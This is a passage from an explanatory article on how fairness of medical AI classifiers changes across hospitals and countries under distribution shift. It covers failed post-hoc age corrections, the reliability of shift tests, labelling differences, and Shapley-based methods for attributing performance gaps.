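- Age: The median was 40 in the United States and 44 in Colombia. The proportions of men and women were similar.
- Conditions: After adjustment for age and sex, three of the 27 categories differed significantly in frequency. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, while actinic keratosis (rough patches caused by sun damage) was more common in the Colombian data.
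- Images: After adjustment for age, sex and condition, one of the outputs used to summarise the photographs differed significantly. The number of photographs also varied. Among older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median was three per case in the United States and five in Colombia.

So none of the three conditions for fairness to carry over holds, but the tests do not show which difference widened the age gap. The larger share of older patients is unlikely to be the cause by itself, because it does not change the model's accuracy on older patients unless the ages within that group also differ. Different disease rates could widen the gap if older Colombians more often have diseases that the model classifies less accurately.

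However, disease rates cannot explain every change. Within a single condition, seborrhoeic keratosis, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, although the number of cases was small and this change favoured older patients.

A third dataset, of 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, differed even more. The median age was 58, and 25 categories differed in frequency after adjustment. The gap in top-3 accuracy between the youngest and oldest adults was 21.3 points.

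In intensive care, the site variable is the type of unit. Schrouff and colleagues added earlier illnesses, treatments, laboratory results and vital signs to the graph. The cardiac patients were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. After adjustment for age and sex, five of 30 earlier illnesses differed significantly in frequency. Treatments also differed significantly after further adjustment. The researchers found no significant direct effect of the unit on laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or on the chance of a long stay (p = 0.18).

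The reason for admission probably influences all these variables, but it was not available to the model or included in the graph. This makes it hard to interpret an arrow from the unit to treatments as a difference in how the units treat similar patients.

### The failed age correction

In the general units, the intensive-care model had an accuracy gap between age groups of about seven points. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted its predictions after training to satisfy equalized odds across ages, using data from the general units. In a separate run, they adjusted them for demographic parity. They then applied each adjustment to the cardiac patients:

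| Measure, by age | General units, before → after | Cardiac units, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap (equalized odds adjustment) | 7 → 0.8 points | 7 → 11.4 points |
| Equalized odds violation (same adjustment) | – → 0.00001 | 0.05 → 0.16 |
| Demographic parity gap (separate adjustment) | 0.05 → 0.00001 | 0.066 → 0.078 |

A team that checked only the general units would have considered both corrections almost perfect. In the cardiac units, the equalized odds correction more than tripled the violation, an increase much larger than the variation between runs. The demographic parity gap also grew, but within that variation, so the results show only that that correction failed to help.

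A correction can create a gap by compensating for a difference that does not exist at the new site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misses 30% of long stays among older patients in the general units and 20% among younger ones. A lower threshold for older patients reduces their rate to 20% as well. Suppose also that the uncorrected model would miss 20% in both groups in the cardiac units. The lower threshold might then reduce the older patients' rate there to 12%, creating an eight-point gap.

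Schrouff and colleagues had expected such a failure. By their analysis, a correction made only at the source is guaranteed to carry over in only a few situations, mainly when only the mix of demographic groups changes. The experiment tested one model and one pair of populations, so it shows that a source correction can backfire but not how often.

They also considered an existing method that keeps only inputs satisfying the conditions for fairness to carry over. No input would have qualified given the arrows in the intensive-care graph, so the model could only have made the same prediction for everyone.

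#### Adding more training data

More varied training data did not solve the problem for skin conditions. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on the US and Australian data together and tested it again in Colombia. Overall accuracy became more similar between the training and test sites, but the largest gap between age groups in how often the model's first choice was correct barely changed, from 11.5 percentage points with US data alone to 11.4. The Australian clinics had many more cancer cases, so the combined data differed from the Colombian data in new ways.

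In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) had more success with synthetic images. They trained an image generator on labelled and unlabelled pictures, used it to produce equal numbers of images for each demographic group while keeping the frequency of each diagnosis the same, and trained a classifier on both real and synthetic images. On skin images from new sources, they report a 63.5% improvement in detecting high-risk conditions and a fairness gap 7.5 times smaller. The method does not identify which shift caused the original gap. The generator learns what each diagnosis looks like from the recorded labels, so the synthetic images could reproduce label errors that differ by group.

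### How reliable the tests are

Schrouff and colleagues checked the procedure on data whose differences they knew. When they compared random samples of the same skin data, the tests wrongly found a difference 2% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the condition, close to the intended 5%. When they removed some younger acne patients from one copy of the data, the tests correctly detected changes in age and acne frequency, but none in the images.

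In another check, Schrouff and colleagues gave each case in one copy of the data a random condition as its label. The tests found changed frequencies in 19 of the 27 categories and no change in the images. They regard the image result as correct because they had not altered the images. But photographs labelled "acne" now showed every kind of condition, so the distribution of images for a given label had changed drastically, and the image test should have detected this. Its failure matters because unreliable labels at one site would change the data in the same way.

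#### Results that are not significant

A non-significant result does not show that a variable is stable. In intensive care, a classifier could identify the type of unit with 87.2% accuracy from demographics, earlier illnesses and treatments. Few cardiac patients therefore had close counterparts in the general units, and the comparison depended heavily on those few. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left the test for long stays underpowered.

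Suppose that, after reweighting, the true rate of long stays is 45% in one type of unit and 40% in the other, and that the weighted data carry as much information as 200 patients from each. The standard error of the difference is then about five points, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference only about one time in six.

How images are summarised also affects which shifts a test can detect. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared tests based on a diagnostic model's outputs with tests based on more general image features. With 250 mammography examinations, the output-based test detected 25% of the scanner changes, while nearly all the feature-based tests detected at least 80%. The output-based test was better at detecting changes in how common a diagnosis was, so they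 recommend using both. Schrouff and colleagues summarised photographs by a model's predictions of the condition, so their positive finding is credible, but a negative one would have been hard to interpret.

#### The assumed graph

The data alone cannot confirm that the graph is right. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give an example with a model that predicts Y as φX. In one version, Y causes X and the average of Y rises from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, X causes Y and the average of X rises by the same amount. In both, the mean squared error changes by

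(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²).

When φ = 0.5 and the average rises from 1 to 3, the error increases by 2 in both versions. A team would attribute the increase to a change in labels in one version and to a change in inputs in the other.

It is reasonable to assume that a skin disease causes the skin's appearance. The causal direction is less clear for the recorded label, because a doctor usually assigns it after looking at the skin. Schrouff and colleagues assume that the label is close enough to the true condition to replace it in the causal graph. Jones and Glocker point out more generally that opposing causal models can fit the same data equally well, and that a fairness measure suited to one can be unsuitable under the other.

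### Different diseases or different labelling

Even if the graph is correct, an arrow from the site to the label could reflect different disease rates or different labelling practices. The tests compare how often each label occurs and cannot assess label quality. Schrouff and colleagues note that several clinicians supplied the US labels, whereas biopsies confirmed some of the Australian ones.

A difference in labelling can also produce an arrow from the site to the images. If doctors at one site record mild eczema under another name, the photographs labelled "eczema" there will show more severe cases, even if the patients and cameras are identical.

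Asking doctors from both sites to label the same cases would help to separate the explanations. Suppose the records show psoriasis in 12% of US cases and 6% of Colombian cases, matched for age and sex. Doctors from each country then label 1,000 cases from both, without knowing where each case came from. The results might be:

| Share labelled psoriasis | US doctors | Colombian doctors |
|---|---|---|
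| US cases | 12% | 7% |
| Colombian cases | 11% | 6% |

The doctors differ by five points on identical cases, while the two sets of cases differ by only one point when the same doctors label them, so most of the recorded difference would come from labelling practice. If both groups of doctors instead found psoriasis in 12% of US cases and 6% of Colombian cases, the patients themselves would differ.

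The team could also use the new labels to measure how much of the fairness gap depends on labelling, by scoring the unchanged model against each group of doctors' labels. If the accuracy gap between younger and older Colombians fell from 13 points to four under the US doctors' labels, labelling practice would account for most of the gap. Only an independent check, such as a biopsy, would show which doctors were right.

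### Why unequal accuracy need not mean a biased model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues argue that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally across groups, because some groups contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, 2025). Several of these researchers also worked on the study by Schrouff and colleagues.

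Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients with clear symptoms and 60% of patients with ambiguous ones, and that nobody could do better with the available information. If 90% of younger patients and 50% of older patients have clear symptoms, accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% for the younger group and 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5% for the older group. This 14-point gap may harm older patients. Retraining on the same inputs cannot close it without making predictions worse for someone, but adding more informative inputs, such as another test, might.

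A model can fit one group poorly and still be as accurate on it as on another if the first group's cases are easier. The skin model's near-equal accuracy across ages in the United States was therefore not strong evidence that it had learned each condition equally well at every age.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing each group with the whole population after reweighting the population to resemble the group. For group a, the statistic is

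Tₐ = performance in group a − performance in the reweighted population,

where each person's weight is proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability of belonging to the group given a control variable V. In the example, if V records whether symptoms are clear, the reweighted population has the older group's half-and-half mix. Its accuracy is also 77.5%, so T is zero and the mix of symptoms explains the gap.

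They suggest three control variables, each of which tests a different explanation:

| Control variable | When it should remove the gap |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The same inputs imply the same chance of the outcome in every group |
| Labels | Only the base rates differ, and the model does not use group membership |
| Model's score | People with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group |

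Pfohl and colleagues tried these comparisons on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in inputs explained much of the variation in performance for a model that predicted income, but generally not for one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Giving the insurance model each person's group improved its predictions for nearly every group.

A value of T near zero does not prove that a model is unbiased. A badly fitted model that ignores group membership can pass the comparison based on inputs, because it makes the same mistakes for similar people in every group. The comparisons may also be invalid if the data do not represent the target population, for example because older patients enter the dataset only when their disease is severe.

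A team learns little from controlling for inputs when the inputs reveal the group almost perfectly. Nearly all the weight then goes to the group's own members, so the team is comparing the group with itself, and the gap disappears whatever its cause. Jones and Glocker found that a classifier could tell patients under 60 from those over 60 with an AUC of 0.80 on one set of skin images and 0.92 to 0.93 on chest X-rays, so the problem would be more serious for X-rays.

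### Splitting a change in fairness into causes

Tests for arrows show which parts of the data changed, but a large change can have little effect on a model's errors. Later methods estimate how much each change contributed. Yang and colleagues' formula for chest X-rays breaks down a new fairness gap by group, while Zhang and colleagues' method breaks down a change in performance by cause.

Zhang and colleagues reweight source cases to estimate how the model would perform if only some parts of the data had shifted. The effect of one shift can depend on whether another has already happened, so they average each shift's effect over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. Suppose accuracy for older patients falls by 4 points if only the mix of diseases changes, by 5 if only the images change, and by 12 if both do. The disease mix accounts for 4 points of the drop when it changes first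 and 12 − 5 = 7 when it changes second, for an average of 5.5. The images account for the other 6.5.

The same calculation can show how much each shift widens a fairness gap. If each shift lowers younger patients' accuracy by 1 point and the two together lower it by 2, the gap between younger and older patients grows by 12 − 2 = 10 points. Of these, 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 come from the disease mix and 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 from the images. The method requires a causal graph, labels from both sites, and source cases that resemble the target cases.

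Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the US Midwest and applied in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age was one cause of the model's poorer results. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in prediction error to age. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. This supports the attribution to age, although each cause's true contribution is unknown.

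Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, used the same approach to separate labelling from imaging. Their models outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans from 53 patients at four centres, with labels from seven annotators. The figures are average contributions to the loss of accuracy, with standard deviations:

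| What the experiment changed | Attributed to labelling | Attributed to imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

On average, the method assigned most of the loss to the factor that had changed. But every standard deviation is larger than its average, so a single result could be misleading. When the annotator changed, the method attributed some of the loss to imaging. Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that part of that loss arose because annotators had labelled different cases. Having all annotators label the same cases would remove this uncertainty.

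*ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute a change in a model's average prediction to changes in how common particular subgroups are. Demographic parity compares average predictions between demographic groups, so applying the method to each group separately could help explain why a parity gap changed. It would not explain a change in error rates.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method that does not need a detailed causal graph. SHIFT first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance, and whether a change in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes is responsible. It then looks for a few variables that could account for the loss. A variable remains a candidate unless the data rule it out, so small samples leave more candidates. Even with 8,000 cases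 from each site, SHIFT detected a planted change in outcomes only 56% of the time in a simulation.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The leading candidate for the cause was the number of earlier emergency visits. They found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer detected a significant loss of accuracy from changed inputs in any subgroup.
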